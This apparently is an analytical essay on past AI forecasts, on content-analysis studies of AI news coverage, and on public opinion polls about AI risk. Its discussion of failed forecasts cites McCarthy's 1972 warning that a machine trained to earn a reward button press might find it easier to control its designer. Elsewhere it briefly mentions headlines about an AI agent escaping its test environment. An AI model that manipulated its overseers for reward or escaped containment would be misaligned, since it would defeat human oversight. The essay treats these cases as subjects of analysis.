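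Suppose a machine can type 100 letters or repair two engines in an hour, and a person can type five letters or repair one engine. The machine is better at both, but it could type 50 letters in the time it takes to repair one engine, while the person could type only five. A firm with a limited number of machines should therefore have them type and leave the engines to people. Simon expected people to keep work that involved handling rough surroundings flexibly, solving some kinds of problems, or serving people face to face.

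Muehlhauser concludes that it is unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI. But the passage doesn't fully make the forecast correct, because Simon began the famous sentence with "Technologically", and in 1980 no machine could do everything a person could. The passage does show that Simon was not predicting mass unemployment. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that automation would cause unemployment worse than in the 1930s, then presents Simon's sentence as a repetition of it, although Simon was arguing nearly the opposite. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Langlois judges that the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well, unlike Simon's better-known forecasts about AI research.

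Publications also give different dates for the sentence. The American Interest dates it to 1956, while American Heritage dates it to around 1967 and gives a deadline of 1985.

### Forecasts that were overconfident

Other forecasts failed on any fair reading. Muehlhauser traced these to their original sources:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
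| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines will set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978 | It did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any human intellect will probably exist before the end of the century | It did not |
| Minsky, 1967 | Creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | It was not solved by the 1990s |

Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that going from there to a human baby would mostly be a matter of expense, and that people could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved his predicted date to about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

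Some of this optimism came from researchers themselves. *Imagining the thinking machine* closely reads about 200 articles from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between the 1950s and 1975. Leading researchers wrote for both magazines, and the articles often likened computers to brains and treated their failings as problems that would soon be solved. The paper challenges Martin's view that computer scientists had tried to correct the misleading headlines behind the public's awe of computers.

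### The experts who disagreed

Not everyone shared these founders' confidence. At a 1961 panel, Minsky suggested that an existing IBM computer might match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, although he added that he doubted it. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on the methods of the day, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct.

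Most early publications on AI did not mention dates, so a collection of dated predictions leaves out most of the field. A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers expected. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said later than that.

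AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* instead reports that almost all participants in the same poll expected to wait more than twenty years. The difference probably comes from how each summary counts people who chose the 20-year option. On either count, most respondents did not expect human-level machines soon. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that time had not yet disproved almost three-quarters of the answers. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022, so the middle group was also wrong, but the largest group was not.

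The survey also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming.

### When the "AI winters" happened

In the familiar story, the promises failed and an "AI winter" followed, in which funding and interest collapsed. Historians disagree about when the first one began. Some date it to about 1973, when the US defence research agency cut its AI funding and a report by the mathematician James Lighthill led Britain to end support at all but two universities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook starts its "dose of reality" in 1966, when a critical report on machine translation led the US government to cancel its translation projects. Russell and Norvig also write that a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert, on the limits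 of simple neural networks, nearly ended funding for that approach.

Nils Nilsson, who helped lead the Shakey project, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes". He says cuts hurt basic research, but the promise of useful applications kept overall funding up. Support for translation or neural networks could still have collapsed while money for other work grew. The chairman of SIGART, an association of AI researchers, welcomed Lighthill's criticism in its newsletter as a chance to examine the field, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons".

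Companies invested heavily in AI during the 1980s, but the promises were different. They bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists to one narrow task. By 1986 one system was saving the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by helping to configure customers' orders. Researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior scientists worried that excessive expectations would end in disaster. Muehlhauser reports that a collection of published forecasts contains only three predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. The collection may have missed some, but there is little sign that experts constantly promised human-level machines in those two decades.

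### What failed forecasts say about new ones

Sceptics still have a reasonable case. Several of the field's most eminent people were badly wrong, always by predicting advances too early, even though they understood the technology better than almost anyone. More recent forecasters may have the same habit. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found that public predictions made before and after 2000 placed human-level AI a similar number of years away. If forecasters give similar timelines whatever the year, they may not be responding to evidence. In 2025 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has watched several waves of enthusiasm, republished his 1988 column on AI's "great expectations" and highlighted passages that he found relevant again.

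A list of failed forecasts makes forecasters seem to have expected AI sooner than they did on the whole, because short forecasts are the first to fail. If, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, ten people had predicted human-level AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30, then 60 of the 90 predictions would have failed by the end of 2010. Ten-year forecasts would make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. AI Impacts argues that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala overlooked this bias in an earlier analysis when they inferred that current predictions probably share the faults of failed ones.

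It also matters whether the forecasters failed independently. Suppose a reader is evenly split between thinking that experts' forecasts come true half the time and thinking that they come true one time in ten. Five independent failures would have a probability of about 3% on the first view and 59% on the second, so the reader should lower the probability of the first view from 50% to about 5%. If all five experts relied on the same mistaken assumption, the evidence is closer to a single failure, which would lower that probability only to about 36%. Early researchers did share assumptions. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled a common belief that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human thought. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of 65 collected forecasts came from three groups of people.

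A missed deadline also doesn't show that the event will never happen. Simon's chess prediction was off by thirty years, but computers did become better than the best human players. Any technology that arrives late will have a record of failed predictions, whether it is one year away or decades away. That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates from anyone. A sceptic who says human-level AI is far away is also making a forecast, and needs evidence about current systems to support it.

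Finally, many warnings do not depend on a date. In the 1972 letter, McCarthy wrote that a machine trained to make its designer press a reward button might find it easier to control the designer than to please him. He considered the systems of the day too primitive to be dangerous, and thought policy could wait until people understood AI well enough to build it. He was preparing for a conference that year at Lake Como, where researchers discussed the social effects of their work. Powell (2023) found that participants predicted risks from machine intelligence but put off acting on them until the technology was more capable. Powell argues that they were disingenuous in claiming it was "too early" to speculate.

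## Counting errors and framings in AI coverage

The stories about Facebook's bots and Moltbook attracted fact-checkers because they were spectacular, so they are a poor guide to how often AI coverage is wrong. Researchers measure that with content analysis, counting defined features in a sample of texts by fixed rules. Many have done this for AI coverage, but most counted tone and frames, and few checked whether the articles were true.

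### How researchers turn articles into percentages

Researchers first choose which outlets and dates to cover. Vicsek and colleagues chose The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal for their influence, and limited the sample to one year so that they could analyze the articles closely. Their results can't represent coverage on television, in local papers or on YouTube.

The next step is to write a search rule, which is difficult because search terms also match unrelated text. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched for the full phrase "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviation because it brought in too many irrelevant results, such as authors with the initials A. I. For a study of headlines, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien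 in the Newsroom*, kept the abbreviation but required capital letters, since "ai" is a French verb. They also removed headlines in which "Bard" meant Shakespeare, not Google's chatbot. Even a good search finds articles that mention AI only in passing. Zai and colleagues found 2,594 articles and dropped about 1,000 because they contained no storyline about AI.

The next step is to write a codebook, a list of the features to count, with definitions precise enough that two strangers would code an article the same way. Vicsek and colleagues' codebook had 40 variables. "Hype rhetoric" covered extremely positive or grandiose expectations of AI, and "disappointment rhetoric" covered statements that AI had fallen short of earlier expectations. Coders then practise on sample articles. Zai and colleagues trained eleven people over three rounds of test coding and adjusted the codebook along the way.

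Finally, the researchers check that the coders agree. The simple percentage of matching answers is misleading when a feature is rare. Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles and mark whether each contains a factual error. They agree that 2 do and 92 don't, and they disagree about 6. Their answers match on 94% of the articles, but two people who almost always answered "no" without reading anything would match nearly as often.

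Krippendorff's alpha, a measure devised by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, allows for this. It compares the disagreement that the coders produced with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the observed disagreement is 6%. The coders gave 200 answers, 10 "error" and 190 "no error". The probability that two of these answers drawn at random would differ is 2 × 10 × 190 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 9.5%. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 and treat results between 0.67 and 0.80 as tentative, so these two coders would need more training.

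Vicsek and colleagues used three graduate students as coders, and the students' agreement scores were mostly above 0.80. The students therefore applied the rules consistently, but the rules may still not measure anything useful. Coders who share a misconception about AI can also agree with each other and all be wrong.

### Letting a program do the coding

Hand coding is slow, so researchers often have a program label the articles. When a feature is rare, the program's mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

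Suppose that 5% of articles contain a certain fault. A program catches 90% of the faulty articles (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of the sound ones (its specificity). Given 1,000 articles, it produces this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty articles | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound articles | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The program flags 14% of the articles, nearly three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the articles it flags have nothing wrong with them. A researcher who didn't correct for these false positives would report that 14% of the stories are faulty.

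The true rate is still recoverable. If *p* is the true share of faulty articles, the share that the program flags is 0.90 × *p* + 0.10 × (1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.05

The correction gives the rate but doesn't identify which flagged articles are faulty. It also depends on knowing the program's error rates, which researchers estimate by coding a random sample of the same articles by hand. Small errors in those estimates can distort the result substantially. If the program wrongly flags 8% of sound articles but the researchers think it flags 10%, the corrected rate is 2.6%, about half the true 5%. Uncorrected figures also understate change over time. If the true rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the flagged share would rise only from 14% to 18%.

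Researchers rarely correct their results for a classifier's mistakes. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) reviewed 48 studies that used trained programs to classify text. Researchers reported the program's accuracy in 85% of the studies but corrected the results in only one. The review's authors also showed that a program's mistakes can produce a false finding. In their test, Perspective, a tool from Google's parent company that rates how toxic comments are, matched human judgments 92% of the time. But it was too likely to label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned race or ethnicity. With Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but the link disappeared with human labels.

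Zai and colleagues coded the same AI coverage by hand and by program, and got different results. Politicians supplied 3.2% of the interpretations of AI by the human count but 32.8% by the program's, because the program counted anyone whose name appeared as the subject of a sentence. An article about a minister touring a chip factory would therefore count as a politician speaking about AI. Journalists' share fell from 62.6% by the human count to 14.6% by the program's, because they seldom name themselves in their own articles. Both methods found that progress was the most common frame, but the human coders found mostly favourable views within it, while the program found more unfavourable ones. Anyone who saw only the program's results would think that politicians had dominated the discussion and that its tone was rather negative.

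### Coverage before ChatGPT

Early counts generally found growing coverage, most of it favourable. Sanguinetti and Palomo cite one that found media interest in AI nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015. In another, Chuan, Tsai and Cho studied five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that attention to ethics rose sharply in the final year. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied British coverage in 2018 and, according to Zai and colleagues' summary, found that business voices led the debate and that ethics was among the most discussed issues, especially in left-leaning outlets.

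Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022. A news database listed AI as a main subject of each article, and the title or first paragraph discussed AI. Coders judged whether each article stressed benefits or costs. They also recorded whether the people it quoted were invested in the AI product under discussion, and counted university researchers talking about their own systems as invested.

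| Articles | Number | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 208 | 46% | 37% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| Only invested people quoted | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others quoted | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested people quoted | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Much of the overall lead for benefits comes from The Wall Street Journal, which published almost half of the articles. If the three newspapers were weighted equally, benefits would lead by only about 42% to 40%.

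An article's tone varied more with whom the reporter quoted than with which newspaper published it. Quoting company spokespeople may well make coverage more positive, but the figures can't prove it, because the topic could determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will call the company, and one investigating biased software will call its critics. Journalists also sometimes added criticism of their own, so drawbacks still dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in AI.

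Most of the articles contained neither hype nor disappointment, but disappointment was more common than hype. Hype was often confined to a sentence or two connected to somebody in the industry. Over half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and over half described AI that worked well. Only five mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues concluded that the coverage was mildly disillusioned, which counts against the idea that newspapers had always hyped AI.

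But the period ended five months before the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 29 June 2022, The Wall Street Journal reported researchers' view that it was "now time to reset expectations" of AI. The researchers complained that some businesses were exaggerating what their systems could do, and they may have been right. Even so, readers who followed their advice would have been surprised before the year ended. A cautious article can mislead as badly as an excited one, so counting cautious articles doesn't show whether the caution was justified.

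Zai and colleagues' sample ends at almost the same point, on 17 November 2022. It covers one serious newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, the UK and the US. In the human count, favourable positions were the most common here too, and ethics was the least common of the six frames.

### Coverage after ChatGPT

AI coverage increased sharply in 2023, but researchers disagree about how its tone changed. Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies in which risks received more emphasis than before, and one in which positive coverage still dominated.

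João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester, the coverage had a common theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", the idea that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course is uncertain. All three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable.

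Sanguinetti and Palomo tried to measure "AI anxiety", by which they mean the unease that comes from portraying AI as a kind of alien that is opaque and independent of people. They collected 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional in each of five countries, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. They scored each headline on nine features and combined the scores into one index. The features included making AI the subject of a human verb, referring to the future or to uncertainty, mentioning dangers, and naming few real people or places.

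The index rose by 10.6% after the launch. It fell by 6.8% in the national papers and rose by 61.4% in the regional ones, and papers that had barely covered AI before tended to have larger increases. The researchers suspect that newsrooms without experience covering AI had more trouble writing balanced stories about it.

That explanation is plausible, but the data behind it are weak. The ten papers together published only 273 AI headlines in the six months before the launch, and two of them, The Guardian and La Voz de Galicia, published 133 of those, so some of the other papers' starting scores must rest on very few headlines. The nine features also don't combine well into a measure of one thing. Their reliability score was 0.587, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

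The score also does not measure accuracy. A headline reporting that an AI agent had escaped its test environment would score high even if it were true, and a false headline about Galician doctors curing a patient with AI would probably score low. Sanguinetti and Palomo regard the image of an independent AI as a misconception, and the index reflects that judgment.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a larger and more recent sample in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They searched for online articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described effects of AI, summarise the harms and sort them into seven categories of risk. They checked the sorting against 300 examples they had labelled by hand. The model scored 0.90 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of true cases a program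 finds with the share of its labels that are right.

Harm to the economy, society or the environment featured in 44.6% of the South African articles but only 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse was the leading concern in the UK, at 38.0%. In the US, discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones. This category included both right-leaning outlets' reports on AI that favoured left-wing views and left-leaning outlets' reports on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour.

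Coverage of AI systems' safety and limitations was similarly split. Left-leaning outlets focused on the flaws of current systems, such as ChatGPT's easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning outlets focused on AI that could cause mass harm or extinction. Two Americans who read about AI safety equally often could therefore have quite different ideas of the danger.

The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they found, largely because of paywalls and dead links, so they probably missed much of the coverage in the kind of newspaper that Vicsek and colleagues studied. Some of the differences between countries are only a percentage point or two, which a program's mistakes could easily produce. Because the researchers set out to count harms, their results can't show whether the coverage as a whole was gloomy.

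### Counting human words for machines

Many critics complain that journalists describe AI as if it were a person. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, counted such wording in 49 articles that BBC News, The New York Times and The Register published in May and June 2023. They found it in 88% of the articles, but 75.5% of the sentences that made claims about AI contained none.

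Both figures are correct, but they count different units. The articles had about 15 relevant sentences each, so even a writer who used human wording only occasionally would probably do so somewhere. For comparison, the researchers coded 601 abstracts from a leading conference on language technology. Only 64% of the abstracts contained human wording, according to the paper's table (its summary gives 74%), but abstracts are shorter, at about six sentences each. The rates per sentence were close, at 24.5% for the journalists and 22.7% for the scientists.

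The journalists did use the strongest wording more often. Shardlow and colleagues separated ambiguous terms, as in a model that "learnt" or "predicted" something, from explicit ones, as in a model that "understands" or "knows". Explicit terms appeared in 7.3% of the journalists' sentences and 2.9% of the scientists'. The ambiguous category is debatable because "learn" is the standard technical term. The researchers considered the judgment so subjective that they didn't calculate an agreement score and had a senior academic settle disagreements, so other coders might well get different percentages. Finding out whether such wording changes what readers believe would take an experiment.

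### The eighteen pitfalls

The best-known list of faults in AI reporting is *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). The two Princeton computer scientists based it on more than 50 articles in The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat.

| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with people | Presenting AI as acting by itself; pictures of robots; comparisons with human intelligence; comparisons with human skills |
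| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; comparisons with electricity or the industrial revolution; unsupported claims about the future; false claims about what a tool does; false claims about what a study found; grand words for ordinary operations |
| Interested sources | Treating a product's makers as neutral; repeating publicity material |
| Neglected limitations | Leaving them out; playing them down; dismissing those who raise them as sceptics; ignoring human labour; giving accuracy figures without context; calling AI an unknowable black box |

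Only two of the eighteen pitfalls are factual errors by definition: false claims about what a tool does and false claims about what a study found. The examples of both come from a 2019 New York Times article about Bakpax, a program for marking homework. The article said the program "teaches itself how to score", but it compared students' answers with correct answers that people had supplied. The article also said research showed that machine learning systems raise students' performance, but the study behind the claim never mentions machine learning. The other sixteen pitfalls mostly concern emphasis, wording and choice of sources, and an article could have nearly all of them without containing a false sentence.

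Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist can help people recognise flawed AI journalism, but it doesn't show how common the flaws are. They counted 19 problems in the Bakpax article alone, but they gave no rule for choosing the 50-odd articles and no count of how many contained each pitfall. If they noticed articles because they were bad, bad articles would be overrepresented. Estimating a rate would require applying the checklist to a random sample.

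Even then, the rate would cover errors in one direction only. Almost all the pitfalls make AI look too capable or too beneficial, and none covers an article that wrongly dismisses something AI can do. This matters even for one of the checklist's own examples of unsupported speculation, a 2021 New York Times prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". ChatGPT came out two months after the checklist. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection to the lack of evidence was fair, but a coder who recorded the sentence as misinformation would have been wrong.

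### Counting factual errors

None of the counts of tone, frames, risks or wording described above is an error rate, because the coders didn't compare the articles with primary sources. An article's tone or framing doesn't show whether it is accurate. Quoting the 46% from Vicsek and colleagues as the share of articles that hype AI, or the 37% as the share that exaggerate its dangers, misuses the figures. The latest AI coverage in any of these samples is from October 2024, long before the stories about Moltbook.

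Counting factual errors is possible but laborious. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a check of general news, not of stories about AI. The researchers examined 100 articles that a detection program had labelled AI-written and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one fabricated claim, such as an invented quotation, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41% of the articles labelled AI-written and 5% of those labelled human-written. With only 100 articles in each group, the true rate for the human-labelled articles could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

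To do the same for AI coverage and estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points, researchers would need a random sample of about 460 articles. They would have to check each article against its source, as Sumner and colleagues did for health news. The codebook would need to cover errors that understate AI as well as those that overstate it, and the sample should include routine stories about software updates as well as stories about robot uprisings.

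The coders would also need to know the subject. *Media Representation of Artificial Intelligence* (Pacheco, 2024) analysed 17 English-language news stories about Facebook's negotiating bots and found that the coverage tended to be sensational, often with little technical analysis. But the paper describes the bots as a GPT model, a type of system that OpenAI introduced in 2018, the year after the bots made the news.

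## Measuring what the public believes about AI and its risks

Researchers mostly use surveys to measure what the public believes about AI, because counting faults in newspaper stories doesn't show what readers believe. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed 251 studies, and nearly 60% of them used surveys. Some survey questions ask about facts, such as how a chatbot produces an answer or whether Facebook shut down its bots in a panic. Others ask people to judge a risk, such as how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or to report feelings, such as worry and excitement.

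Researchers can mark only the answers to factual questions right or wrong. Risk judgments and feelings have no agreed answer to check them against, though they may rest on false beliefs.

Some survey questions that look factual have no agreed answer. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 49% of American adults who use large language models, the programs behind chatbots, think the models are smarter than the users themselves. This belief can't readily be called a misconception, because there is no agreed way to compare a person's intelligence with a program's, and the models have improved greatly since the survey.

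### What people get wrong about chatbots

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and published the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the questions about chatbots. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew what a chatbot does when somebody asks it something:

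| Answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned (correct) | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Blind guessing among four answers would give each about 25%. The public chose the right answer barely more often than that, but 45% chose the database, which looks like a real misconception. Many people seem to think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database.

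The marking is a little harsh, because ChatGPT could already search the web in 2025, and a user who had watched it do so had some reason to pick the database. But a search only gives the model pages to work from. The model writes the answer itself, so it can misstate something it has just looked up.

Some respondents probably clicked without reading. About one in twenty chose each of the least plausible answers, such as that chatbots mainly control robots (5%) or that a person writes every reply (6%). If careless clicking explains all of those choices, it also adds about five points to every other answer, including the right one.

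People did somewhat better on how AI learns to write, with 39% choosing the correct answer, that it reads huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers wrote down rules, and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. Only 51% knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI has made up, and 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind".

Apart from that last one, the common mistakes make chatbots seem more limited than they are. A script can't write anything new, and a program that follows written rules does only what its programmers told it to. Both are nearly the opposite of the scheming machine in the Moltbook headlines. But Searchlight could find only the misconceptions it listed. Its four answers about how a chatbot replies didn't include "it thinks the question over as a person would", so the poll doesn't show how many people believe that.

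No pollster appears to have asked a national sample about the false stories that Facebook's engineers panicked in 2017 or that bots plotted on Moltbook, so the share of people who believe either one is unknown. A poll would need to correct for false memories, for example by also asking about an invented story, because people often say they remember events that never happened. If 30% said they remembered the Facebook story and 22% said they remembered the invented one, the true share who remembered the Facebook story would probably be nearer 8% than 30%.

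Surveys on whether AI is conscious have the opposite problem, since pollsters have asked the question but no one knows the correct answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers. Respondents were asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group thought it quite likely. Both groups thought it more likely than not that such a system would exist by 2100.

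### How worried Americans are

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter said the pace was about right.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 that used different questions. Negative views led in all five, by widely varying margins. In March, 55% of Americans told one pollster that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% said more good than harm. In Ipsos's October survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

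Pew Research Center (2026) has the most useful trend, because since 2021 it has asked much the same question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% by August 2023 and has hardly moved since. In June 2026 it was 52% again, with 9% more excited and 37% equally both. Those three flat years need explaining if each wave of alarming headlines makes the public more worried. Other questions show a different trend. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

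Polls about extinction seem to contradict each other. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. The same month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a much lower figure from 3,008 registered voters. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* also reported a much lower figure, but it asked about technology in general.

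| Source | Date (2026) | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | About two-thirds |
| YouGov | March | Very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May to June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

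Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the September polls followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, but most of it probably comes from the wording. Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Some people may answer based on how likely that is, and others based on how terrible it would be. Somebody who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly say "very concerned", just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk, which is fair if "a risk" means any chance above zero, but it would be wrong to report that 73% expect AI to wipe people out.

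Even the 27% of voters who thought extinction likely may be less worried than that answer suggests. Jain found that 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and that a quarter both thought extinction likely and left AI off that list. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name AI, or roughly one in thirteen of the people who thought it likely. People who thought extinction likely were therefore hardly more likely than other voters to name AI as a top issue. They may think extinction is centuries away, or that politicians can do nothing about it, or they may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

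The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac University asked adults to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents doing harm. But most Americans do worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) covers 32 countries and reports that 35% of Americans call AI's effect on society today negative, while 10% call it positive. Americans are also more pessimistic than people in most of the other countries about jobs and online disinformation.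 This matters for academic work on "the public" because 28.3% of the studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* are about the United States, roughly three times the share of any other country.

### How the question changes the answer

In 2025, Ipsos asked Americans whether the advantages of AI products and services outweigh their disadvantages, and they split almost evenly. Pew asked about concern and excitement, and concerned respondents outnumbered excited ones by five to one. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that people were not judging the same "AI" in the two polls. The Ipsos question probably brings to mind a photo editor or a map, while Pew's is about a change in daily life as a whole. Ipsos also asked for a verdict on products and Pew for a feeling, and a person can find a chatbot handy while dreading what it will do to the job market.

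The answer options matter too. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement in a single answer. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults about each feeling separately. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Since those add up to 115%, at least 15% must have been both. So one newspaper could accurately report that 35% of Americans are excited about AI, and another that only 9% are more excited than concerned.

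Some changes of wording make little difference. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade and 42% expect a negative one. In *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked about society over the next 20 years and got similar results, 16% and 40%. The gap was smaller when Pew asked people about the effect on them personally, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative.

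A "not sure" option lets people with no opinion say so. In that Pew survey, 13% were unsure about AI's effect on society and 19% about its effect on them personally. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that the share who are unsure reaches the high teens or low twenties on some AI questions. Without that option, some of these people would pick an answer anyway, and the middle one is an easy choice. Some of the 37% who feel "equally" concerned and excited may not have thought about it much.

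Some survey respondents tend to pick whichever answer they read first. Pew Research Center therefore rotates the order of the answers when it asks whether AI will lead to more jobs or fewer, so that these people split evenly between the two. In June 2026, 71% of respondents expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more, a gap far too wide for answer order to explain.

Finally, polls differ in how they find people. In a probability sample, pollsters choose people at random, for example by writing to random addresses. Opt-in panels take anyone who signs up, which is cheaper but lets in more people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. Roser left opt-in polls out of the comparison for this reason. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. Careless answers distort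 estimates of rare beliefs the most. If 3% of people hold a belief and one respondent in ten answers yes or no at random, the poll will show nearly 8%. A poll on whether people believe an absurd story about AI would be especially prone to this error.

Errors from opt-in panels are usually smaller for common opinions. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), which used an opt-in panel, found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, seven points more than AP-NORC found in September. Democrats gave almost the same answer in both polls (77% and 76%), but the share of Republicans who agreed was 68% in YouGov's poll and 54% in AP-NORC's. The two panels may have recruited different sorts of Republicans, or Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer.

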